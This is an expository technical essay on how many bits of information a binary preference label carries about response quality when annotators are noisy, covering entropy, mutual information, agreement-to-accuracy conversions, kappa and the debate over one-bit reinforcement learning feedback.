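# How much information one pairwise preference label carries when annotators are noisy

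## Preference labels, entropy and mutual information

A preference label records which of two responses an annotator, the person giving the label, judged better. For example, an accountant reads a client's question about depreciation and two written answers, A and B, and marks B as better. The label records only "B over A", not how much better B was or why the accountant thought so. An expert is an annotator with professional knowledge of the subject, such as the accountant here.

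Preference labels can take a lot of expert time to produce. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave experts a work request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts also wrote down their reasons, but the benchmark's headline figures, the rates at which AI models beat or tie with human professionals, use only their rankings.

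Preference labels are mainly used to rank AI systems and to train them. On Arena, a public leaderboard, users see two anonymous responses side by side and vote for the better one (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In training, a reward model learns from preference labels to score responses. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on learning from human feedback, describes the reward model as compressing complex human judgments into one number. Training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a response depends on the difference between the two scores. When annotators record more than a choice, developers often discard the extra information. In an early Anthropic project described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators marked their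 preference on an eight-point scale, which the researchers reduced to a binary signal for the reward model.

### Entropy and the bit

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. Shannon (1948) introduced the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Its usual unit is the bit, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, and N such relays can store N bits.

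A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Now take a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Heads is hardly news, and information theory puts the surprise at log₂(1/0.9), or 0.152 bits. Tails is big news, at log₂(1/0.1), or 3.322 bits, but it comes up only one time in ten. The average surprise is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, and that average is the entropy of the coin. For any outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability p, the same calculation gives the binary entropy formula:

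H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| p | H(p), in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.55 | 0.993 |
| 0.60 | 0.971 |
| 0.65 | 0.934 |
| 0.70 | 0.881 |
| 0.75 | 0.811 |
| 0.80 | 0.722 |
| 0.85 | 0.610 |
| 0.90 | 0.469 |
| 0.95 | 0.286 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 |

The formula is symmetric, so a coin with a 30 percent chance of heads has the same entropy as one with a 70 percent chance. Entropy changes slowly near p = 0.5 and fastest near certainty. A 60/40 coin has only 0.029 bits less entropy than a fair coin. Entropy falls by 0.531 bits as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, then by another 0.469 bits as p rises from 0.9 to 1, a range only a quarter as wide.

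Shannon wanted a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and gives the same total whether a choice happens all at once or in stages. He proved that only formulas of this logarithmic form meet all three requirements. Bits can be added because of the last requirement, so two independent tosses of a fair coin have 2 bits of entropy in total.

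A preference label also has two possible values, so it has an entropy. If an observer thinks responses A and B are equally likely to win, the label has 1 bit of entropy for that observer. If response B is blank, almost anyone can predict the label, so its entropy is close to zero.

### Mutual information

Entropy measures the uncertainty about one variable, while mutual information measures how much observing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Both are measured in bits.

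Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a friend lifts the cup, looks and reports the result. A listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the friend is always right, the report removes all of it and carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever side is up, a listener who hears "heads" should believe heads with probability 0.9. That belief still has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the report carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the coin. In symbols, with X for the coin and Y for the report,

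I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The quantity is symmetric, so H(Y) − H(Y|X) gives the same number. Read that way round, it is the uncertainty about the report, less the part of that uncertainty that comes from the friend's mistakes.

A label that is right 90 percent of the time carries only about half a bit of information. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* explains this kind of loss with the example of a telegraph that sends 1,000 binary symbols a second, evenly split between 0 and 1, while noise flips one in a hundred. Fewer than 990 bits a second get through, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. An uncertainty of 0.081 bits remains after each symbol, so the true rate is 919 bits a second. For the receiver to correct nearly all the errors, an observer who could see both ends of the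 line would have to send at least the missing 81 bits every second.

Shannon then considers noise so strong that each received symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the sender transmitted. No information gets through, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. Subtracting the errors would still give a rate of 500 bits a second, because about half the symbols are correct by chance.

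### The coin-toss label

Suppose an annotator doesn't read the responses and instead tosses a fair coin for each pair, marking A on heads and B on tails. Nobody can predict these labels better than chance, so each has a full bit of entropy, and storing a thousand of them takes a thousand bits. But the mutual information between such a label and which response is better is zero, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the responses. For the same reason, the label carries no information about the size of the gap between the responses, the label another annotator would give, or the reasons anyone might have for preferring one response.

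So a label can have high entropy and still carry little information about something else. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both are measured in bits and people loosely call both "information". A count of bits for a preference label therefore means little unless we know what the bits are about.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, the share of pairs in which an annotator chose item A ranged from 52.8 percent to 70.0 percent across annotators. Someone who chose A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise would produce labels with an entropy of 0.881 bits. Entropy alone cannot show whether that annotator saw better work in position A or favored whichever item came first.

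The difference between a label's entropy and the information it carries matters when choosing which pairs to annotate. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, treat a preference label as a binary variable, equal to 1 when the annotator prefers the first item, and assume that unknown parameters govern the preferences. The information a label carries about the parameters is its entropy minus the average entropy it would still have if the parameters were known.

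A small case shows why the subtraction is needed. Let there be two equally likely hypotheses about what annotators want, and three pairs of responses to choose from:

- For one pair, the first hypothesis predicts A with certainty and the second predicts B with certainty. The label has 1 bit of entropy, none of it would be left for someone who knew the right hypothesis, and so the label carries 1 bit about which hypothesis is right.
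- For another, the hypotheses give A a probability of 0.9 and 0.1. The label again has 1 bit of entropy, but 0.469 bits of that is noise, which leaves 0.531.
- For the last, both hypotheses predict an even split, perhaps because the responses are nearly identical. The label still has 1 bit of entropy, and it carries nothing about the hypotheses.

Selecting pairs by label entropy would not distinguish among the three. Houlsby and colleagues point to toy demonstrations in which a selection rule of that kind performed badly on classification problems because it repeatedly chose the noisiest cases. Subtracting the part of the entropy that comes from noise fixes this problem. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) uses the same subtraction to choose which galaxies to label, and calls a galaxy informative only in the sense of "informative for the model". A label that is useless to one model, because earlier data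 already settled the question, could still be very informative for another.

Measuring labels in bits is limited because it ignores meaning, which Shannon set aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A label comparing two answers about chest pain can carry the same number of bits as a label comparing two limericks.

### The reference order

The information a label carries about which response is better depends on the standard used to judge them. The reference order is the order of the two responses under a stated standard, such as careful expert consensus. Without a standard, we can't call a label an error because there is no reference order to compare it with.

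For example, an annotator might compare two responses to a patient who asks whether a lump needs attention. Response A is blunt and accurate, response B is kind and a little vague, and the annotator picks B. That label is an error if the instructions put truthfulness above tone, but it may well be correct if the standard is what most patients would choose.

Instruction sheets could plausibly define the reference order. Lambert reports that the buyers and sellers of preference data agree on long documents full of corner cases and priorities. But Lambert's *Lecture 8* also lists as open questions whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values, and whether their disagreement is noise or signal. Developers use preferences largely where no answer is simply right, so they can't expect the subject matter to settle these questions. The reference order is also only relative. If both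 responses are wrong, it puts the less wrong one first.

Researchers judge labels against different standards. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes the whole population of annotators as ground truth. If each person has a fixed opinion about a pair, the true value for that pair is the fraction of people who prefer B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that each annotator has a private utility for every response, that a random disturbance shifts these utilities at the moment of choice, and that the annotator picks the response whose shifted utility is higher. Two people can then disagree without either making an error, because an error occurs only when the disturbance makes an annotator choose the response with the lower private utility.

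A label's accuracy can depend heavily on whose preference it is measured against. Suppose 70 percent of a population firmly prefer B and 30 percent firmly prefer A. A label from a randomly drawn annotator matches the majority's preference 70 percent of the time, but it matches the annotator's own preference every time.

Even after choosing a standard, we may not know what it implies for a given pair. By the variance formula in *Judging with Confidence*, ten annotators drawn from that 70/30 population would estimate the share preferring B with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers know the correct order in a simulation because they set it in advance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generates 300,000 labels with Bradley-Terry noise and can therefore count how many differ from their noiseless counterparts, which is 33.6 percent.

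### Label accuracy and agreement rate

Label accuracy, q, is the probability that a label matches the reference order. In the simulation just described, q is 66.4 percent. A label chosen by coin toss has an accuracy of 50 percent under any standard that doesn't allow ties, so 50 percent is the chance baseline.

The agreement rate, written a, is the probability that two annotators give the same label to the same pair. It is much easier to measure because it requires only a second annotator and no reference order. Most studies with human annotators report this rate. The 71 percent that Patwardhan and colleagues give for their experts is an agreement rate, so it does not measure how often the experts were right.

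Annotator agreement can be high when label accuracy is low. Lambert mentions verbosity among the known biases in preference data. If two annotators always choose the longer response, their agreement rate is 100 percent, but their label accuracy is zero on pairs where the shorter response is better by the stated standard.

A single measurement can sometimes be read as either label accuracy or an agreement rate, depending on how one treats the human judgments in it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses AI models to judge work on GDPval tasks. Three of these judges had agreement rates with one another of 72.3 to 77.2 percent. One of them also matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9 percent, with wins and ties counted together. This figure is the AI judge's label accuracy if the experts' verdicts are the standard, but it is another agreement rate if the experts only approximate the standard.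 With only 32 comparisons, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55 to 84 percent.

GDPval's experts disagreed with each other on 29 percent of comparisons, which suggests the more cautious reading. Estimating label accuracy from an agreement rate requires an assumption about how annotators' mistakes are related. The simplest assumption, that their mistakes are independent, fails if annotators share a preference for long answers.

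## Why a binary label carries at most one bit, and what that limit leaves open

A coin-toss label has a full bit of entropy and carries no information about anything else. The reverse can't happen: no label carries more information than it has entropy. To see why, let Y be the label and X whatever we hope to learn from it, such as which response is better, how big the gap is, or why the annotator chose as they did. Then

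I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The remaining uncertainty, H(Y|X), is never negative, so the subtraction can only bring the total down, and I(X; Y) is at most H(Y).

The other half of the proof is that a two-valued outcome has at most one bit of entropy. If one value has probability p, the slope of the binary entropy formula is log₂((1 − p)/p). The slope is positive while p is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative beyond it, so entropy climbs to a single peak at p = 0.5, where it equals exactly 1 bit. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* gives the general rule: n possible outcomes have an entropy of at most log n, which they reach when all are equally likely. (A label with a third value for ties could therefore carry up to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.) Putting the two halves together,

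I(X; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ 1 bit

The bound holds whatever X is. Even if X combines which response is better, the size of the gap and the annotator's reasons, the label carries at most one bit about all of them together. For the same reason, we can't add up the information a label carries about separate targets. If two annotators never make mistakes, one annotator's label may carry 1 bit about which response is better and 1 bit about the other annotator's label, but adding these would count the same bit twice.

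Shannon also shows that the entropy of several outcomes taken together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, with equality only if they are independent. A thousand binary labels therefore carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, enough for about 125 characters of plain text. GDPval's experts needed slightly more than an hour per comparison. At an hour each, a thousand labels would take one person about six months of full-time work. The same limit sets a minimum number of labels for sorting a list of responses.

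### Predictable labels carry less

A label can carry a full bit only when the observer considers both outcomes equally likely. If a reward model predicts a label with 90 percent confidence, the label has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which is the most information it can add. A thousand such labels would carry at most 469 bits.

These limits are averages over the possible labels. With 90/10 odds, as in the coin example, the likely label carries 0.152 bits of surprise and the unlikely one carries 3.322. A single unexpected label can therefore carry more than one bit of surprise, but nobody can collect such labels on demand, because a label we could predict would not be surprising.

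The calculation also assumes that the forecast is well calibrated. Suppose the reward model is 90 percent confident on a set of pairs, but only 70 percent of the labels match its forecasts. Its average surprise is then 0.7 × 0.152 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.103 bits per label, which is more than one bit. The same forecasts made with 70 percent confidence would have an average surprise of 0.881 bits. The other 0.222 bits come from the model's overconfidence and aren't information from the annotator, so the limit still holds.

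An unpredictable label can carry more information than a predictable one, but it may still carry very little. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons why annotators might split evenly over a pair. The responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that busy annotators miss, for example because the worse one is fluent but contains a hidden mistake. In Xing's model, an attention factor multiplies the reward gap. If attention is zero and annotators have no default preference for either side, both labels are equally likely however large the gap is. When attention is low, the information a label carries about the gap grows roughly with the square of attention, so halving attention leaves about a quarter of the information.

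Xing also measured the shortfall in an existing perceptual experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter set the angles, so each choice had a known correct answer. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since they averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Comparing bars is much simpler than comparing legal memos, so I wouldn't expect the same numbers for memos.

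The one-bit limit applies to the label alone, though, and an annotation platform that records response times can learn something the label leaves out.

### The texts were there first

A preference label adds at most 1 bit to the two responses it compares, although the responses themselves hold far more. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's article about efficient fine-tuning, estimates that typical training text holds around 1 bit per token (a word or piece of a word), so two responses of 500 tokens each would hold about 1,000 bits. A developer who has the responses already has those bits before the expert labels them. If T stands for the texts, the label adds I(X; Y|T), which is at most H(Y|T), which is at most 1 bit.

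A preference label has to be read with the two responses it compares. If a developer shuffles which response appears as A and which as B, the label "B" alone gives no information about what experts prefer. Read with the responses, it can carry up to one bit, which is still the most a binary label can carry.

### One label and billions of parameters

Training on a single label can change every parameter of a reward model, and there may be billions of them. It seems odd that one bit could do this, until we count the changes that were possible. Before the label arrives, the texts, the current parameters and the training rule already determine what will happen if A wins and what will happen if B wins. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to A, and let g be the direction in parameter space that raises A's score relative to B's. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, the parameters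 move in proportion to

- (1 − p)g if the label is A
- −pg if the label is B

With p = 0.9, the label only selects between two updates, 0.1g and −0.9g. The vector g may have billions of components, but the annotator did not choose any of them.

Thinking Machines proves a similar result for policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a model's successful outputs more likely. The update is a vector computed from the model's own output, multiplied by a number that depends on the reward. Only that number can carry new information about what the reward favors, so the update can't carry more of this information than the number's entropy, however large the model is. Thinking Machines adds that this limit may not hold for other kinds of reinforcement learning. A method that also learns to predict its surroundings could get more information from each attempt.

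*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with an example. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model, the same training procedure and the same inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She wants Bob to have her trained model. Sending the parameters could take billions of bits, but she can send just the labels, and Bob can repeat the training to get the same model. A thousand preference labels take at most 125 bytes, and can take less if the model predicts some of them well, because she can use shorter codes for those.

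The mutual information between a binary label and the hypothesis cannot exceed the label's entropy, I(X; Y) ≤ H(Y), which is at most one bit. Donoway and colleagues reject this limit. They argue that a label can rule out all but one of m hypotheses, removing log m bits of uncertainty, and that its mutual information with the hypothesis can therefore be large even when its entropy is small. A particular label can remove that much uncertainty, but their conclusion about mutual information contradicts the inequality.

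If there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about what experts want, the uncertainty is 10 bits. For some pair, say only one hypothesis predicts A and the other 1,023 predict B. An A label removes all 10 bits but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, while a B label removes only 0.0014 bits. The average is 0.011 bits, which is exactly the label's entropy. A pair that splits the hypotheses 512 to 512 removes 1 bit whether the label is A or B, and no pair can remove more on average.

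Their own formal result is consistent with the limit. It caps what one example can contribute to their measure of learned information at the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which is 1 bit for a binary label. They illustrate the result with a special case in which each label fits an equal share of the hypotheses and the observed label fits exactly one. With two possible labels, there are only two hypotheses, and so 1 bit of uncertainty to remove.

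### A small amount of information can be worth a lot

The number of bits a label carries doesn't measure how much the label matters to a decision. Suppose a publisher must print one of two answers, has no idea which is correct, and can buy a label that is right 90 percent of the time. The label carries 0.531 bits about the correct answer and cuts the chance of printing the wrong one from 50 to 10 percent. It is worth $4 if a mistake would cost $10, and $400,000 if a mistake would cost $1 million, though it carries the same 0.531 bits in both cases.

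A label can also carry information without changing a particular decision. Say the publisher is already 95 percent sure that answer A is correct, and the label is right 80 percent of the time. The label carries about 0.056 bits, but even after a label for B, the publisher should still be 83 percent confident in A and would print A either way.

How much a few bits help a model depends on what it can already do. *Bits That Count*, a study of how much information language models absorb in fine-tuning, found that a few bits from a single example could often give a model much of its best performance on a task if it already had the underlying ability. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. By analogy, a handful of preference labels might be enough to show a model which of two familiar writing styles a law firm wants, but would hardly be enough to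 teach it the law.

### The dispute over one-bit feedback in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model often works through a long task and receives only a pass or a fail at the end. The case that this is inefficient rests on a simple product:

bits per unit of computation = attempts per unit of computation × bits per attempt

Long tasks make the first factor small, and very hard or very easy tasks make the second small. If a model passes with probability p, the result of an attempt has an entropy of H(p), which reaches a full bit at a 50 percent pass rate. A model guessing among 100,000 equally likely answers passes one time in 100,000, so each result carries about 0.00018 bits on average, while being told the right answer would give it 16.6 bits. On average, being told the answer gives at least as much information as learning whether a guess was right, because anyone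 who knows the answer can check the guess.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, estimates how much information each token offers in training. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, each token offers about 3 bits once training is well under way. A reasoning task that takes more than 10,000 tokens yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, and the longest tasks of the time, at around a million tokens each, yield less than one bit per million tokens. The essay treats these figures as upper limits, and notes that partial credit could raise them and that some information is much more useful than the rest.

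The reply is that the count is correct but doesn't measure progress. Most of the bits in ordinary text concern wording and incidental detail, while a pass or fail concerns what the developer wants to improve. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model learning from a worked solution can't tell which parts matter, so it has to learn the incidental phrasing along with the useful steps. With pass/fail rewards, the features that help correlate with passing, and the rest average out over many attempts. If the model makes k attempts at a problem, it gets at most k bits of useful information, since the attempts contain no useful signal without their results.

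Morris and colleagues tested how little a model needs to change. They trained an open model of about 7.6 billion parameters on 7,500 school math problems, making four attempts at each problem in each of three passes. This gave 90,000 results, and so at most 90,000 bits. They updated only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, so the finished update could hold at most 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83 percent.

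The jump probably overstates how much math the model learned. In another set of runs by Morris and colleagues, the untrained model already scored 88.2 percent on the same test, and training 13 parameters raised its score to 91.8 percent, so part of the larger gain may have come from the prompt or the answer format. The average over six math benchmarks is more convincing. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent when all the parameters were trained. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly needed a different style, such as writing longer solutions. They tested only math, and models from another family needed about ten times as many trained parameters to match the results.

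Larger training runs are also consistent with the reply. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. The two sides are largely compatible, because pass/fail feedback supplies very few bits, but those few can be enough if the model starts close to what the developer wants. A model that knew no language would almost never pass, so each failure would give it almost no information.

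### What carries over to preference labels

A preference label also carries at most one bit, though a few bits can still make a large difference to a capable model. The per-token estimates apply less well to preference labels. A pass/fail result becomes uninformative when a model nearly always fails, but an expert can compare two failed attempts and say which came closer, so the two possible labels can be about equally likely even when the pass rate is near zero. Expert labels are also usually limited by the expert's time rather than by the computation needed to generate the responses. A comparison that takes an hour yields at most one bit for that hour, whether the responses are 500 tokens long or 50,000.

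Automatic checks can also grade millions of attempts, which experts can't do. A reward model trained on expert labels can score millions of responses, but its scores contain no new information about what the experts want. If the developer collected 1,000 labels, those labels contribute at most 1,000 bits to later training, however many responses the reward model scores. Any other information in the scores has to come from what the model had already learned.

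The claim that one-bit feedback is nearly all signal depends mostly on pass/fail rewards. Morris and colleagues used an exact-match check, which compares the model's final answer with a stored one and always returns the same result for the same answer. Nearly all the entropy in its results is therefore information about whether the answer matches. An expert comparing two responses, however, may misread one, favor the longer one, or choose almost at random when they are nearly equal. All of this adds entropy to the label but no information about which response is better.

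## From agreement rates to bits

The simplest way to account for an annotator's mistakes is to treat the annotator as a binary symmetric channel, a standard model of a noisy communication line. The channel takes one of two symbols as input and flips it with a fixed probability that is the same for both. Here the input is the reference order, the output is the label, and the flip probability is 1 − q, where q is label accuracy.

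Take a learner (a person or a reward model learning from the labels) who has no idea beforehand which response is better. For this learner the label has 1 bit of entropy, and H(q) of that comes from the annotator's mistakes. The information the label carries about the reference order is therefore

I = 1 − H(q)

The friend who misreported one coin flip in ten was a channel of this kind, with q = 0.9. A label carries 0.278 bits at 80 percent accuracy, 0.119 at 70 percent, and 0.029 at 60 percent. A thousand labels at 60 percent accuracy carry at most 29 bits about which responses are better.

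The numbers fall this fast because of the shape of the entropy curve. Write d = 2q − 1 for the label's edge over a coin toss, so that d is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect annotator. Then

1 − H(q) = (1/ln 2) × (d²/2 + d⁴/12 + d⁶/30 + …)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. For a small edge only the first term matters much, so the information grows roughly with the square of the edge. Going from 60 to 70 percent accuracy doubles the edge and about quadruples the information.

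A learner who already leans one way gets less, as the publisher who was 95 percent sure of answer A did.

### Agreement is lower than accuracy

The formula uses q, but most studies report the agreement rate, a. Substituting a for q at 70 percent agreement gives 0.119 bits, which in the simplest case is too low by a factor of about 2.6.

Suppose two annotators each match the reference order 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 64 percent of pairs and both wrong on 4 percent. Two wrong labels on the same pair are the same label, since there are only two to choose from, so the annotators agree on 68 percent of pairs. In general,

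a = q² + (1 − q)²

and solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement is lower than accuracy because a mistake by either annotator usually breaks it.

| Agreement rate, a | Label accuracy, q | Bits about the reference order, 1 − H(q) | Bits about another annotator's label, 1 − H(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.029 |
| 70% | 82% | 0.31 | 0.119 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 | 0.278 |
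| 90% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.531 |

The confusion of a with q turns up in experiments. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) noted that human annotators often disagree on around 25 percent of pairs or more, and simulated this by mislabelling 25 percent of their dataset. But two annotators who each made independent mistakes on 25 percent of pairs would disagree on 37.5 percent. To produce 25 percent disagreement, each would have to make mistakes on about 15 percent, and each label would then carry 0.40 bits about the reference order instead of 0.19. The choice is still reasonable, because Coste and colleagues put typical human agreement at 60 to 75 percent and their noise corresponds to 62.5 percent, but it represents noisier annotators than the 25 percent figure suggests.

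*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition about judging which of two stories is more like a third, converted agreement to accuracy more carefully. Annotators disagreed on 406 of 1,237 items, so they agreed on about 67 percent, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 79 percent. The paper reports 78 percent, from a similar calculation that also allows for a bias toward one position.

The square root also has a negative branch. Two annotators who are each right only 18 percent of the time agree on 70 percent of pairs, just like two who are right 82 percent of the time. We can't tell these cases apart from the agreement rate alone, so the conversion has to assume that annotators do better than chance. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) makes a similar assumption when it combines labels from several people, who may make mistakes but whose labels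 must lean toward the truth. Karger, Oh and Shah also assume this in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011), and point out that it follows naturally if we define the truth as whatever most of the crowd agrees on.

### Predicting another annotator's label

1 − H(a) is the information one annotator's label carries about the label another annotator would give to the same pair. This holds if each annotator chooses A and B equally often and the two labels match with probability a, because the first label then acts as a channel to the second with accuracy a. At 70 percent agreement, one label carries 0.119 bits about the other.

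The count 1 − H(a) requires no reference order and holds no matter how the annotators' mistakes are related. When the mistakes are independent, it is lower than the count for the reference order, because the second annotator's label is noisy too. It is the right count for a developer who wants to predict which response the next expert will choose, but finding out which response is better requires q, and therefore an assumption about the mistakes.

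Kappa, the usual correction for chance, is closely connected to both. If e is the rate of agreement expected by chance, kappa is (a − e)/(1 − e). When annotators choose A and B equally often, e is one half, and

κ = 2a − 1 = (2q − 1)²

The second equality assumes that annotators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Under those assumptions, kappa equals d², the square of the edge. Agreement of 70 percent therefore means a kappa of 0.4. For the story comparisons, 67 percent agreement predicts a kappa of 0.34, close to the 0.33 that *SemEval-2026 Task 4* reports for Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure.

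Kappa depends on how balanced the labels are. If both annotators choose A on 70 percent of pairs, they would agree 58 percent of the time by chance, and the same 70 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.29. Researchers can largely avoid this imbalance by shuffling the order of the two responses separately for each annotator and recording which response won rather than its position.

Karger and colleagues measure a crowd's quality by the average of (2q − 1)² across workers, and show that the number of labels needed per question for a given reliability is inversely proportional to it. If all the workers are equally accurate, this average equals kappa, so a fall in kappa from 0.4 to 0.2 would roughly double the labels needed.

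Kappa values from tasks with different numbers of options aren't comparable. *KappaAcc* (Bakeman, 2022) describes a program that calculates how accurate two simulated observers would have to be to produce a given kappa, assuming they are equally accurate and work independently. In the worked example, two observers sort 120 events into five categories and agree on 69 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.61. To produce that kappa, the simulated observers would need to be 82 percent accurate. With two balanced options, they would need to be 89 percent accurate to produce the same kappa, and 69 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.38. Bakeman concludes that no single kappa is good enough for every task, and that researchers should ask whether their observers are accurate enough. I think this applies to preference labels too, as long as the accuracy figure is reported with its assumptions.

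### Annotators of unequal accuracy

If two annotators have different accuracies, q₁ and q₂, and independent mistakes, then

2a − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

One agreement rate gives only the product of the two annotators' edges. Agreement is 70 percent when a perfect annotator is paired with one who is right 70 percent of the time, and also when both annotators are right about 82 percent of the time.

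With a third annotator, each annotator's accuracy can be calculated from the agreement rates. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 70 percent of pairs, 1 and 3 also on 70 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62.5 percent. The products of their edges (an edge is twice the accuracy minus 1) are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of annotator 1's edge, 0.64, so the edge is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90 percent. The other two annotators are each 75 percent accurate. Their labels carry 0.53, 0.19 and 0.19 bits respectively about the reference order, even though annotator 1 agrees with the others only 70 percent of the time. According to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), each annotator's error rates can generally be recovered from three annotators who label enough of the same items, provided none of them labels at random and their mistakes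 are independent.

A learner can get much more information from each label by knowing which annotators are reliable. Karger and colleagues describe a crowd of "hammers", who are always right, and "spammers", who answer at random. If 63 percent of annotators are hammers, two annotators drawn at random agree on 70 percent of pairs. A learner who can't tell hammers from spammers gets 0.31 bits per label (see the table), while one who can ignores the spammers and gets 0.63 bits per label on average.

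### Clear pairs and coin tosses

Pairs differ too, and this causes more trouble for the conversion. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes higher disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) model an extreme case in which annotators always agree on easy items and choose at random on hard ones. They call this a simplification, but their own work on metaphor gives it some support, since annotators who returned to a text after four to eight weeks retracted some of their earlier markings.

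Suppose annotators label 40 percent of pairs correctly because the answer is clear, and label the other 60 percent at random. Two annotators then agree on all the clear pairs and on half the rest, so their agreement rate is 0.4 + 0.3, or 70 percent. Kappa is still 0.4, but it is now the share of clear pairs, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show. Average label accuracy is also 70 percent, since half the random labels are correct. The conversion formula would have given 82 percent.

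The information in a label now depends on whether the learner can tell which pairs are clear. If it can, 40 percent of the labels carry 1 bit each about the reference order and the rest carry nothing, for an average of 0.40 bits per label. If it can't, it has to treat every label as 70 percent reliable and gets 0.119 bits from each. A reward model might well identify two nearly identical responses as a coin toss, but it is less likely to identify a clear pair when the deciding difference is an error that only an expert would notice.

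These two figures are the extremes of what 70 percent agreement allows. Suppose each pair has its own accuracy, which is at least 50 percent and the same for all annotators, and that annotators make mistakes independently on any given pair. Each pair then has its own edge, d, between 0 and 1. Annotators agree on a given pair with probability (1 + d²)/2, so an overall agreement rate of 70 percent fixes only the average of d², which is 0.4.

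Take a learner who knows the accuracy on every pair. By the series above, the information from one label is a sum of powers of d² with positive coefficients. Plotted against d², it starts at 0, ends at 1 and curves upward. Two things follow:

- The curve lies on or below the straight line from 0 to 1, so a label never carries more than d² bits. The average is at most 0.40 bits, and reaches that only if every pair is either clear or a coin toss.
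- Spreading out the values of d² raises the average height of the curve. The average is therefore lowest when all pairs are equally hard, at 0.31 bits.

A learner who knows nothing about difficulty can use only the average accuracy. No edge is above 1, so d is never less than d², and the average edge is at least 0.4, which makes the average accuracy at least 70 percent. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so the average edge is at most √0.4, or 0.63, which makes the average accuracy at most 82 percent. The label then carries between 0.119 and 0.31 bits. Partial knowledge of the difficulties gives an amount between those for no knowledge and full knowledge, so the full range at 70 percent agreement is 0.12 to 0.40 bits.

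The same argument gives a range of 1 − H(a) to 2a − 1 bits for any agreement rate a. The range is 0.03 to 0.20 bits at 60 percent agreement and 0.28 to 0.60 bits at 80 percent. Substituting a for q in the formula gives the bottom of the range, which is correct if pairs are as uneven as possible and the learner can't tell them apart.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves similar limits for tasks with any number of possible labels, in order to test whether a model is more accurate than the people who labelled its test data. Under the paper's assumptions, annotators' accuracy is at least their agreement rate and at most its square root, so 70 percent agreement puts accuracy between 70 and 84 percent. With two options, the upper limit falls to 82 percent because two wrong labels always match. The lower limit assumes that when one annotator is wrong, the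 other is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake.

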